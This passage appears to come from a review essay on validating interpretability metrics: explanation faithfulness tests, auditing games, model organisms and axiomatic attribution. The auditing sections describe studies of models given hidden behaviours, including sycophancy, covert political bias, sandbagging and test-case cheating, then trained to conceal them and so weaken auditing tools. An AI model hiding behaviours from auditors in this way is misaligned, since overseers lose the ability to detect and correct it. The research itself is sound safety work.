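| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | As above | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.345 / 0.898 |
| Simulatability | The explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.501 / 0.501 |

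Only Filler Tokens was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Of the 56 scores in the table, 16 are 0.5 or lower. Simulatability is close to 0.5 because its scores are so coarse that the two explanations nearly always tie. A yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens had the same problem and scored 0.500 on fact-checking with Qwen, compared with 0.828 for the graded version.

An earlier version of the study reported worse results, with all the metrics often failing to beat chance. In that version, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures, which gave Simulatability a score of 0.013 instead of 0.501 on fact-checking with Qwen. They also included a seventh metric, Counterfactual Edits, which changes the question and checks whether a new explanation mentions the change. They later dropped it because it needs a new explanation each time, while their test uses fixed pairs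 of explanations.

Ties don't account for the whole improvement. The score for Filler Tokens rose from 0.280 to 0.893 on fact-checking with Gemma. Even if every pair it originally failed had been a tie, the new rule would have raised the score only to 0.64. The published version counts a rise in confidence against an explanation, and reports that ignoring the direction of the change gives very different results. A change in how the metric was calculated may therefore explain the rest of the improvement.

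### Why Filler Tokens did well

The success of Filler Tokens may have little to do with faithfulness. Its score is the model's confidence in its answer after the explanation, minus its confidence after a row of dots. Once dots have replaced the two explanations, the remaining texts are almost identical, so the second term nearly cancels when comparing them:

score(Berlin) − score(London) ≈ confidence after the Berlin explanation − confidence after the London explanation

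The metric therefore gives the better score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. Zaman and Srivastava also tried a variant that replaces each explanation with the same short string, which makes the cancellation exact. This variant's diagnosticity was higher on three tasks and about the same on counting.

The main experiments edited facts by putting them in the prompt and telling the model to use them, so the Berlin copy was an ordinary model with the false fact about Berlin written above the question. Unsurprisingly, an explanation that agrees with the prompt makes the model more confident than one that contradicts it. This could happen even if the model would have given the same answer without any explanation.

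### Did the edits work?

The labels in this test are correct only if the edit worked. If the sentence about Berlin has no effect on the model, the Berlin explanation is no more accurate than the London one. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. If the edit worked, the explanation that matches it should have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly all fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the models already had strong knowledge about capital cities. They advise against relying on the analogy results.

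When the fact is in the prompt, low perplexity is weak evidence that the model used the fact to answer, because language models readily repeat text they have just read. A stricter check would be to ask the model about consequences of the fact, such as which city a visitor to the French parliament should fly to. Zaman and Srivastava mention such benchmarks but judge that building one for their tasks would take too much work.

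They did repeat three of the tasks with MEMIT, a method that edits facts by changing the weights, and all four with explanations that the edited models wrote themselves. The results for Filler Tokens on Qwen were:

| Where the false fact was | Who wrote the explanations | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Researchers | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
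| Weights | Researchers | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
| Prompt | The model | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

Some of these drops may be due to bad labels rather than a bad metric. The weight edits were much less successful than the prompt edits on fact-checking, so a score near 0.5 on that task is weak evidence about the metric. But they were more successful on counting, where Filler Tokens also fell to chance. The models' own explanations often didn't mention the edited fact in the analogy and counting tasks, so neither explanation was clearly the more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava don't report this problem for fact-checking, so the drop there from 0.828 to 0.485 is harder to dismiss.

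They found no significant difference between the two sources of explanations for the metrics in general, averaged over tasks, but the best metric changed. Paraphrasing, which had been among the worst in the main experiment, came first overall with the models' own explanations.

Results also varied with model size. In instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, the diagnosticity of Filler Tokens on counting rose from 0.663 with 7 billion parameters to 0.903 with 72 billion. On the less reliable analogy task, it fell from 0.934 to 0.218.

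Causal diagnosticity improves on random explanations, but most of the evidence comes from facts supplied in the model's context and explanations the model didn't write. The metric that scored best in those tests may not be the best for evaluating a model's own explanation of something it learned in training.

### Auditing games

Many interpretability tools produce material, such as a list of active features, rather than scores for explanations. A person then has to work out from that material what the model is doing. Researchers can test such a tool by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an investigator who doesn't know what it is can use the tool to find it. This is called an *auditing game*.

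In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its responses were rewarded. In a later game, investigators who could only prompt the models could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Human teams are hard to assemble, and they can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

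Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model. One version always flattered the user, one subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

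Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. *Transcript distillation* trains the model on example conversations that show the behaviour, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains it on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They used 40,000 reports of fictional tests in which the model had displayed it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so they trained the models not to, using two methods. Applying each combination of planting and concealment methods to 14 behaviours gave 56 models.

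To check that each model had acquired its planted behaviour, they tested it in 50 scenarios designed to bring that behaviour out. Every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, especially for familiar faults such as flattery, but comparisons between tools are still fair because the agent had ten guesses whichever tool it used.

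With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools did not use the model's internals. One of them, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised success to 58.0 per cent. Tools that used the model's activations helped less, and only on some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, five such tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models given the stronger concealment training, they reduced success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

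These figures don't measure faithfulness directly, because a tool can produce correct information that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Their agents also used tools that didn't involve activations poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

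Tools can also produce false findings. One tool adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations, a technique called *steering*. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3 per cent overall. Because the behaviour was planted, we can tell that this tool misled the agent. But we can't count every false finding, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original Llama's own quirks, so a surprising report might be true.

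How a behaviour was planted affected success as much as the choice of tool did. Average success across tools was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. Testing a tool only on the first group would therefore make it look much more effective than testing it only on the second.

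### The traces that training leaves

Planting a behaviour can also leave traces in the model that have little to do with how the behaviour works. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Their method compares a model before and after the planting:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.
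2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activations from the altered model's, and average the result over all the passages.
3. Translate this average difference into words, or add it to the altered model's activations while the model writes and see what comes out.

One model had learned a set of false facts about baking cakes. The difference translated into words such as "Culinary", even though the passages weren't about food. Another model had trained only on lists of numbers known to induce a preference for cats. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

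They then gave the results to an AI agent and asked what the training had been for. This agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models at identifying the broad aim, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

The method succeeded, since the models really had changed in these ways, but natural behaviours may not leave similar traces. Minder and colleagues think the cause is a form of overfitting. Every training example is about cakes, so the model can lower its training error by shifting its activations towards cakes whatever the input. Their experiments support this, because removing the shift made the altered models worse on the planted material and better on unrelated text. Such a shift would do much less to lower training error if the model picked up a behaviour from a few examples scattered through its ordinary training.

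A trace can also reveal the subject of the training without revealing the behaviour. In the cake example, the agent concluded that the model had trained on professional cooking instructions, which scored 3 out of 5, but an auditor would want to know that the model held false beliefs about baking. The cat example is more encouraging because the method found the preference itself, even though the training data contained no cats.

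Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace but sometimes made the planting less effective. They warn that other artefacts may remain.

### The same behaviour, planted in seven ways

To test whether the planting method affects how easily tools can find a behaviour, researchers can plant the same behaviour in several ways and compare the results. AuditBench did this to some extent, but it did not ensure that the different versions showed the behaviour equally often. A tool might therefore do better on one version because that version showed the behaviour more often.

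Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They made 61 model organisms with three harmless behaviours from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. They trained one set on eight false facts about baking cakes, another to favour Italian dishes whenever food came up, and the third to mention submarines in military contexts.

Six of the seven training methods altered a finished model using example conversations, invented documents, or pairs of better and worse responses (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh, the *integrated* method, repeated one stage of OLMo's original training with the behaviour worked into the data. It is the closest to how a model might acquire a quirk naturally, and it was possible only because OLMo's developers had published their training data.

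Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all versions came within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate. On irrelevant prompts, the behaviour appeared in only 0.14 per cent of responses on average. They also had an AI investigator read ordinary outputs from each model. It could too often guess the behaviour of the document-trained submarine models without any tool, so they left those models out of the main results.

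They then tried four tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.
- Steering here means adding the before-and-after difference to the activations, as Minder and colleagues did.
- The *logit lens* translates activations from any layer into words, as if that layer were the last.
- The *Jacobian lens* is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

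Sparse autoencoders gave too little usable signal to include in the main comparison.

The tools' performance varied widely between versions of the same behaviour, and the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. The most consistent pattern was that the integrated version was among the hardest to read. With activation oracles and steering, it had the lowest score or close to it for every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens was an exception for the Italian food behaviour.

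Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on responses written by other models, mostly their model organisms. Each student started from the other base model, so an Italian-food version of Gemma would teach a plain OLMo. The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it far less often:

| Model | Accuracy of activation oracles |
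|---|---|
| Model organisms trained directly, on average | 41.1% |
| Integrated version only | 10.8% |
| Students of those organisms, on average | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on response pairs after the fact | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the model. A student model avoids these traces because it learns the behaviour from its teacher's ordinary responses. If this is right, tools applied to a typical model organism are partly detecting an unusual writing style.

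Mixing in unrelated text, the remedy proposed by Minder and colleagues, did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. New training data for the submarine behaviour did make it harder to find, even when the training method and the strength of the behaviour stayed the same. Shuffling the data made little difference, so the variation between methods is unlikely to be random noise, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only on the cake models.

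Some low scores may not be the tools' fault, because the oracles read activations from prompts that did *not* trigger the behaviour. A model that favours Italian food only when discussing food may have nothing about Italy in its activations while it discusses tax law. In that case, an oracle that doesn't mention Italy describes those activations faithfully. High accuracy on such prompts may depend on the kind of constant shift that Minder and colleagues found. If so, the integrated and student models were harder because there was less to find in their activations. Tests on prompts that do trigger the behaviour would help to show whether the tool failed or the information was absent, but the tool would then have to reveal something that isn't already clear from the model's output.

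The tools also did best when they could compare the altered model with the original. Developers auditing a new model often have no original that differs from it only in the behaviour of interest.

The study used very small models and three harmless quirks, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models or for behaviours such as deception. Its main finding, which doesn't depend on those percentages, is that a tool can score very differently on two models that show the same behaviour equally often. A score from one model organism is therefore weak evidence about a tool.

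### What a fair stand-in would need

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three requirements for a model with a planted behaviour. The model must show the behaviour when it should, and not when the trigger is absent. It must keep the original model's general abilities, including its knowledge and conversational quality. Its written reasoning and activations on ordinary prompts must also look like the original's.

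They list eleven earlier studies, all of which measured the planted behaviour but none of which fully measured conversational quality. They credit AuditBench only with measuring the behaviour, which is slightly unfair because Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether their models still followed instructions.

Among the cake models from the Lottery study, Wang and colleagues found two that both showed the false beliefs about 71 per cent of the time, but one chatted normally and the other kept repeating itself. If a tool failed on the second model, the failure might only reflect the damage to the model rather than a flaw in the tool.

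Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of the Lottery models and found that the logit lens worked better on the less damaged ones. Its performance correlated with scores on a general knowledge test (0.76) and with conversational quality (0.61). More realistic models are therefore not always harder to interpret, although the integrated and student models were. In a new set of models with planted medical biases, the Jacobian lens revealed more of a racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of a gender bias in models with better conversational quality (−0.40). As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, these are only correlations, and they don't provide a simple rule for correcting a tool's score.

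The medical models also complicate the advice to mix in other data. Their activations on ordinary text revealed almost nothing about the planted bias, even without mixing, so narrow training doesn't always leave a readable trace. Adding general conversations made their written reasoning *less* natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up habits such as bullet points from the added text. Wang and colleagues recommend training on response pairs and then moving the model part of the way back towards the original:

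new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the model keeps the full effect of the training, and at q = 0 it is the original model. In one model with an age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias just as strong and improved both medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning. The bias became too weak at 0.6 and below.

The requirement that activations look natural is partly circular. Wang and colleagues measure it by applying a version of the method from Minder and colleagues and counting how many of the resulting words relate to the planted behaviour. Models therefore score best when this method fails to reveal that behaviour. If a researcher kept only the best-scoring models and used them to evaluate the same method, it would be certain to fail, and similar methods might be at a disadvantage too. The requirement is safer for choosing models on which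 to test tools that work differently.

A model with a planted fault can resemble the original model without resembling a model whose fault arose naturally. If a model became deceptive over months of training, its activations might differ from an honest model's in many ordinary situations, so a test that excluded such differences would be too hard.

The evidence supports matching the strength of the behaviour across the models being compared and planting it by several methods, including integrated training or student models where possible. Szablewski and colleagues recommend much the same. Researchers could also add a control model trained on the same subject without the behaviour, for example on accurate documents about baking. If a tool gives the same report for that model as for one with false beliefs about baking, it has detected the subject rather than the beliefs.

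A metric or tool that succeeds across all these variations at least doesn't depend on one training recipe. It is less certain to find a behaviour that nobody planted, and tools of the same kinds have struggled with natural behaviours. A planted behaviour, like a network built with a known mechanism, is a fair stand-in only if whatever the tool relies on is also present when the behaviour arises naturally. Imitating natural training makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

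## Justifying a metric by axioms or by definition

Even when no true explanation is known, we can state requirements that any true explanation would have to meet. For instance, if an input never affects a model's output, a correct list of importance scores should give that input zero. An axiom is such a requirement applied to every model. The strategy is to write down the axioms, find the method that satisfies all of them, and trust its output because the method was derived from the axioms.

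Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated three possible causes of a bad score: unnatural altered inputs, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method. This is a version of the validation regress, which axioms seem to avoid because they need no test cases.

### What the axioms require

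The usual axioms concern the scores a1, a2, … that a method gives to the features of an input x to a model F. The scores are relative to a *baseline* b, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input | a1 + a2 + … = F(x) − F(b) |
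| Sensitivity | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a score other than zero | If only xi ≠ bi, and F(x) ≠ F(b), then ai ≠ 0 |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | If F does not depend on xi, then ai = 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | If F = G everywhere, then scores(F) = scores(G) |
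| Linearity | Adding two models together adds their scores | scores(pF + qG) = p × scores(F) + q × scores(G) |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | If swapping xi and xj never changes F, xi = xj and bi = bj, then ai = aj |

Several popular methods violate sensitivity or implementation invariance. The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as a network with one input can show. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output has changed by 1, but the gradient gives the feature a score of zero because the curve is flat at 2. DeepLIFT and a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, violate implementation invariance.

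Implementation invariance has larger consequences than most of these axioms. If one network computes XOR as "A or B, but not both" and another as "A without B, or B without A", the axiom requires identical scores for both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that attributions must ignore every aspect of the implementation. That is reasonable for claims about how outputs depend on inputs, but it can't be required of all explanations, because a circuit is a claim about the implementation. The axioms therefore cover only one part of faithfulness.

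### One solution, or several

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the procedure is to start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

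Here M is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are on, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consider all methods whose scores add up to approximate the output, a class that includes LIME and DeepLIFT. They require three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in model A as in model B, whatever other features are present, its score is no lower in A than in B. The Shapley value is the only method in the class with all three properties.

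The theorem is valid, but it doesn't by itself establish that Shapley values give the true explanation. Lundberg and Lee prove it "for a given simplified input mapping", so someone must already have decided what it means for a feature to be absent.

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady income (x1 = 1) and a clean credit record (x2 = 1). The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant with both is approved. How much did each feature contribute?

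| Baseline | Switch x1 first | Switch x2 first | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): neither | x1 adds 0, then x2 adds 1 | x2 adds 0, then x1 adds 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0): income only | x1 adds 0, then x2 adds 1 | x2 adds 1, then x1 adds 0 | (0, 1) |

Both answers add up to 1, as completeness requires, and both satisfy the other axioms. Symmetry doesn't rule out the second answer, because it applies only when the two features start from the same value. The first answer explains why the bank approved this applicant and not someone with neither qualification, while the second explains why it approved this applicant and not someone with an income and a bad record. Neither answer is a mistake, but a researcher who checked a metric against "the" Shapley values would find the metric's result right with one baseline and wrong with the other.

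The ambiguity remains even with a fixed baseline, because there is more than one way to remove a feature. For example, a model might output x1 and ignore x2, on data where the two are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. One way to remove a feature is to draw a new value for it regardless of the other feature. For the input (1, 1), x1 then gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. Another way is to average the output over the cases in the data that match the remaining features. Knowing x2 then reveals x1, so each gets 0.25, and x2 gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. Lundberg and Lee define their SHAP values in the second way but usually estimate them by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to the first.

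There is also a rival theorem with a different winner. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues derived from their axioms, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input:

ai = (xi − bi) × (average gradient of F with respect to xi along the line)

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that satisfies all the axioms in the table. Shapley values satisfy the same axioms by averaging over many paths. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies several later sets of axioms that also single out integrated gradients. This strengthens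 the case that it is a natural choice, but each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Adding more axioms can make the list impossible to satisfy. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. This is because equally accurate models can rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a ranking that stays the same across models must either be wrong about some of them or leave the pair unranked.

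*Feature Attribution from First Principles* keeps only the linearity axiom and starts from very simple models that output 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, whose explanations its authors consider certain. They add up these explanations to explain other models. This is sensible, but it again relies on known answers, which axioms were meant to replace.

### The impossibility theorem

People usually want to know something more practical than how a model's output divides up relative to a baseline. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions that satisfy the axioms can answer such questions.

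Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear. The linearity they need is weak: if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
2. The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. An all-black image nearly always does.
3. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are made of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

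A user then has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output", and sees only the attribution. Let specificity be the chance of a correct verdict when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each for the model on which the user does worst. Under the three conditions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

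Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat the coin.

A case with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A's output always equals its input. Model B's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 when the feature is 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at the input. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in each model. Yet raising the feature slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The proof shows more generally that any local behaviour can occur with any score.

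The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most trained networks. Any summary that leaves out part of a model will fail on some model. Bilodeau and colleagues address this limitation with two further results. The first averages over a family of simple curves, ax^n − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under certain baselines, any complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

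The second is a set of experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 examples. To find the true local behaviour, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and ran the model on 20 altered copies. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment, both at identifying which way to move a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

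So the plain gradient, which violates sensitivity and completeness, was sometimes the more reliable guide to the model's behavior near an input. This isn't surprising, since both tasks are local and so is the gradient, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients also reflect the model's behavior between a distant baseline and the input. Users do rely on these two methods for local questions, even though the methods arguably address a different one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be correct, but it doesn't follow from the scores.

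Their way out is to state the task precisely and then run the model many times. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. With n random trials, one can avoid false alarms entirely and detect a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)^n

If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 1 − 0.6^5, or 92 per cent, for a single feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten features. The approach is therefore feasible for a handful of features but not for every pixel of an image. Claims this narrow are useful for validating metrics because anyone can test them by measurement, as with the confirmed claims about pairs of attention heads. Bilodeau and colleagues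 used such measurements as their ground truth.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than the theorem suggests, because scores for single features can also fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It describes the earlier theorem as being about complex functions, which is a little unfair because the theorem already applies to functions with two linear pieces. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, which changes the form of the explanation but does not refute the theorem.

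### Principles for the metric itself

Axioms can also apply to the metric directly. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for metrics that score feature attributions:

- *Local contextualisation*: the preferred explanation should be able to change from one input to another.
- *Model relativism*: the preferred explanation should be able to change when the model changes. Agreement with human annotations fails this, because the annotations stay the same whatever the model does.
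- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data. Comprehensiveness fails this, since it relies on remnants such as "I this movie. The".

Their metric, AXE, satisfies all three. For each input, it takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and uses only those to find the most similar cases in the real dataset. It then checks whether the model's most common output for those cases matches its output for the input. The score is the share of inputs for which the two outputs match, and computing it doesn't require deleting anything or inventing inputs.

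In their illustration, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. If an explanation for the point at (2, 2) names the first feature, the point's nearest neighbours on that feature all have an output of 1, so they predict its output correctly. If the explanation names the second feature, the neighbours have a mixture of 1s and 0s, and the prediction is no better than chance. A rival metric, PGI, disturbs the top features and measures the change in output. It scores both explanations zero until the disturbances are large enough to cross the model's boundary, by which point many of the disturbed points no longer resemble the data.

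The main test used models built to discriminate by a protected feature, such as sex or race, on real data about credit and crime. On artificial inputs like those LIME or SHAP generates, the models used a harmless feature instead. A good metric should score explanations that name the protected feature above those that name the harmless one. AXE did so in all ten set-ups. PGI failed in three, and its companion PGU, which disturbs the *unimportant* features, failed in seven.

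This is strong evidence that AXE resists one kind of deception. But the evidence comes from a test on models with a known mechanism, not from the principles behind the metric. Rawal and colleagues knew which feature mattered because the models had been rigged. They also checked whether metrics gave low scores to random explanations, which is the test with explanations known to be false.

AXE also has a weakness that these tests don't address. It measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, but a feature can predict the output without influencing it. If a credit model uses only an applicant's sex, and the data also include a title such as "Mr" or "Ms", an explanation that names the title will score about as well as the true one. AXE can also give a low score to a feature that the model does use. In the earlier model with x1 = answer + noise and x2 = noise, x2 by itself doesn't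 help predict the output, so with n = 1 an explanation that names x2 scores no better than chance, although the model uses it every time.

The on-manifold principle makes the first error unavoidable. If two features are always equal in the data, a model that outputs the first and a model that outputs the second agree on all real data, so a metric that obeys the principle must score any explanation identically for both. The dummy axiom, however, requires the first feature to get all the credit in one model and none in the other. A metric that obeys the principle therefore cannot prefer the explanation the axiom requires for both models. Both requirements sound reasonable, and choosing between them means deciding whether faithfulness concerns only the inputs a model will receive in practice.

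Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, start from a single criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness. It holds that the more a perturbation changes the model's function, the more it should change the explanation. Their measurement accounts for the curved geometry of both the model and the explanations, which earlier metrics ignored. They applied it to text, images and tables, and to explanations as different as LIME scores, statements by language models and sparse autoencoders.

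The study's code, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms, benchmarks the criterion with MetaQuantus, the same group's earlier noise test for metrics. Unlike the test of AXE, MetaQuantus needs no known answers, but it measures reliability rather than validity. An explanation can also change along with the model without being faithful. If a method gave every pixel a score equal to the model's confidence, its scores would follow the model perfectly but wouldn't show which pixels mattered.

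### Defining faithfulness as whatever the metric measures

A bolder approach is to define faithfulness as whatever the metric measures. If the metric is comprehensiveness, then "faithful" just means "has high comprehensiveness". This avoids the regress, since a definition cannot be false. Few people defend this approach openly, but it is close to common practice. For example, Kumar (2026) holds in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that one must evaluate faithfulness by building a stand-in model from the explanation and measuring how far its outputs are from the original model's.

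But the metric's score can then rise without improving anything a user cares about. In Hsia and colleagues' example of a short film review, their wrapper raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible for this review, without changing the highlighted words or the model's output for the review.

They obtained similar jumps in practice. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as they define them, add up to at most 1. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised the total for LIME from 0.16 to 1.00. On film reviews, it raised the total for randomly chosen words from −0.05 to 0.77, about twice what LIME scored without the wrapper. Anyone who defines faithfulness by these two metrics has to accept that the wrapper made random words a highly faithful explanation.

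This position is consistent, but a high score then no longer supports the conclusions people draw from it, such as that the model relied on the word "great" in a real review. Defining the metric this way avoids the regress, but it also drops the claim that made the metric worth validating.

Revising a metric's definition to fix a flaw doesn't necessarily work. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator trained on text with random words hidden, partly to catch explanations that merely signal the predicted label. But Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of signalling the label that get the best possible score.

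Rawal and colleagues point to a related problem that arises without any trickery. Many metrics measure how well an explanation's scores predict the model's output at points near the input. For any such metric, one can design an attribution method that optimizes it directly. If the metric uses squared error and points made by adding random noise to the input, that method is essentially LIME. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient. If the points instead mix the input's values with the average values in the data, it becomes SHAP. The choice of points therefore largely determines which method scores best, and a leaderboard based on such a metric mainly shows how close each method is to the one that optimizes the metric. AXE has the same problem, since a method could search for the features with the best AXE score.

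Shanklin and colleagues defend a more careful version of the idea. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that an explanation alone doesn't determine what is being claimed. A list of highlighted words might mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. On this view, each metric exactly tests one claim, and it remains open which claim the explanation's users need to be true.

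Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the baseline. The official guidance gives some help in choosing a baseline, but it permits two different ones, people who only just passed or all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others unresolved.

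The purposes of the notice can also conflict. One is to discourage discrimination, which requires the notice to give the reasons the model used. Another is to help applicants improve. Suppose someone with neither a steady income nor a clean record applies to the bank that requires both. Compared with an approved applicant, each shortcoming accounts for half the difference in outcome. If the notice has room for one reason and names the income, that reason is accurate, but the applicant could find steady work and be refused again because of their record.

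This account explains why sound metrics can disagree, and it gives people a way to argue about which to use. It covers only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. All eight metrics therefore give the same scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways, so none can test whether a circuit is the right one.

### What carries over to real models

A conclusion about a metric drawn from tests on a compiled program or a planted behaviour may not hold for an ordinary trained model. Axiomatic arguments avoid this problem, because a theorem about all models applies to the largest language model as well as to the loan rule. But no theorem could prove that the axioms express what faithfulness requires, because "faithfulness" has no agreed mathematical definition to compare them with.

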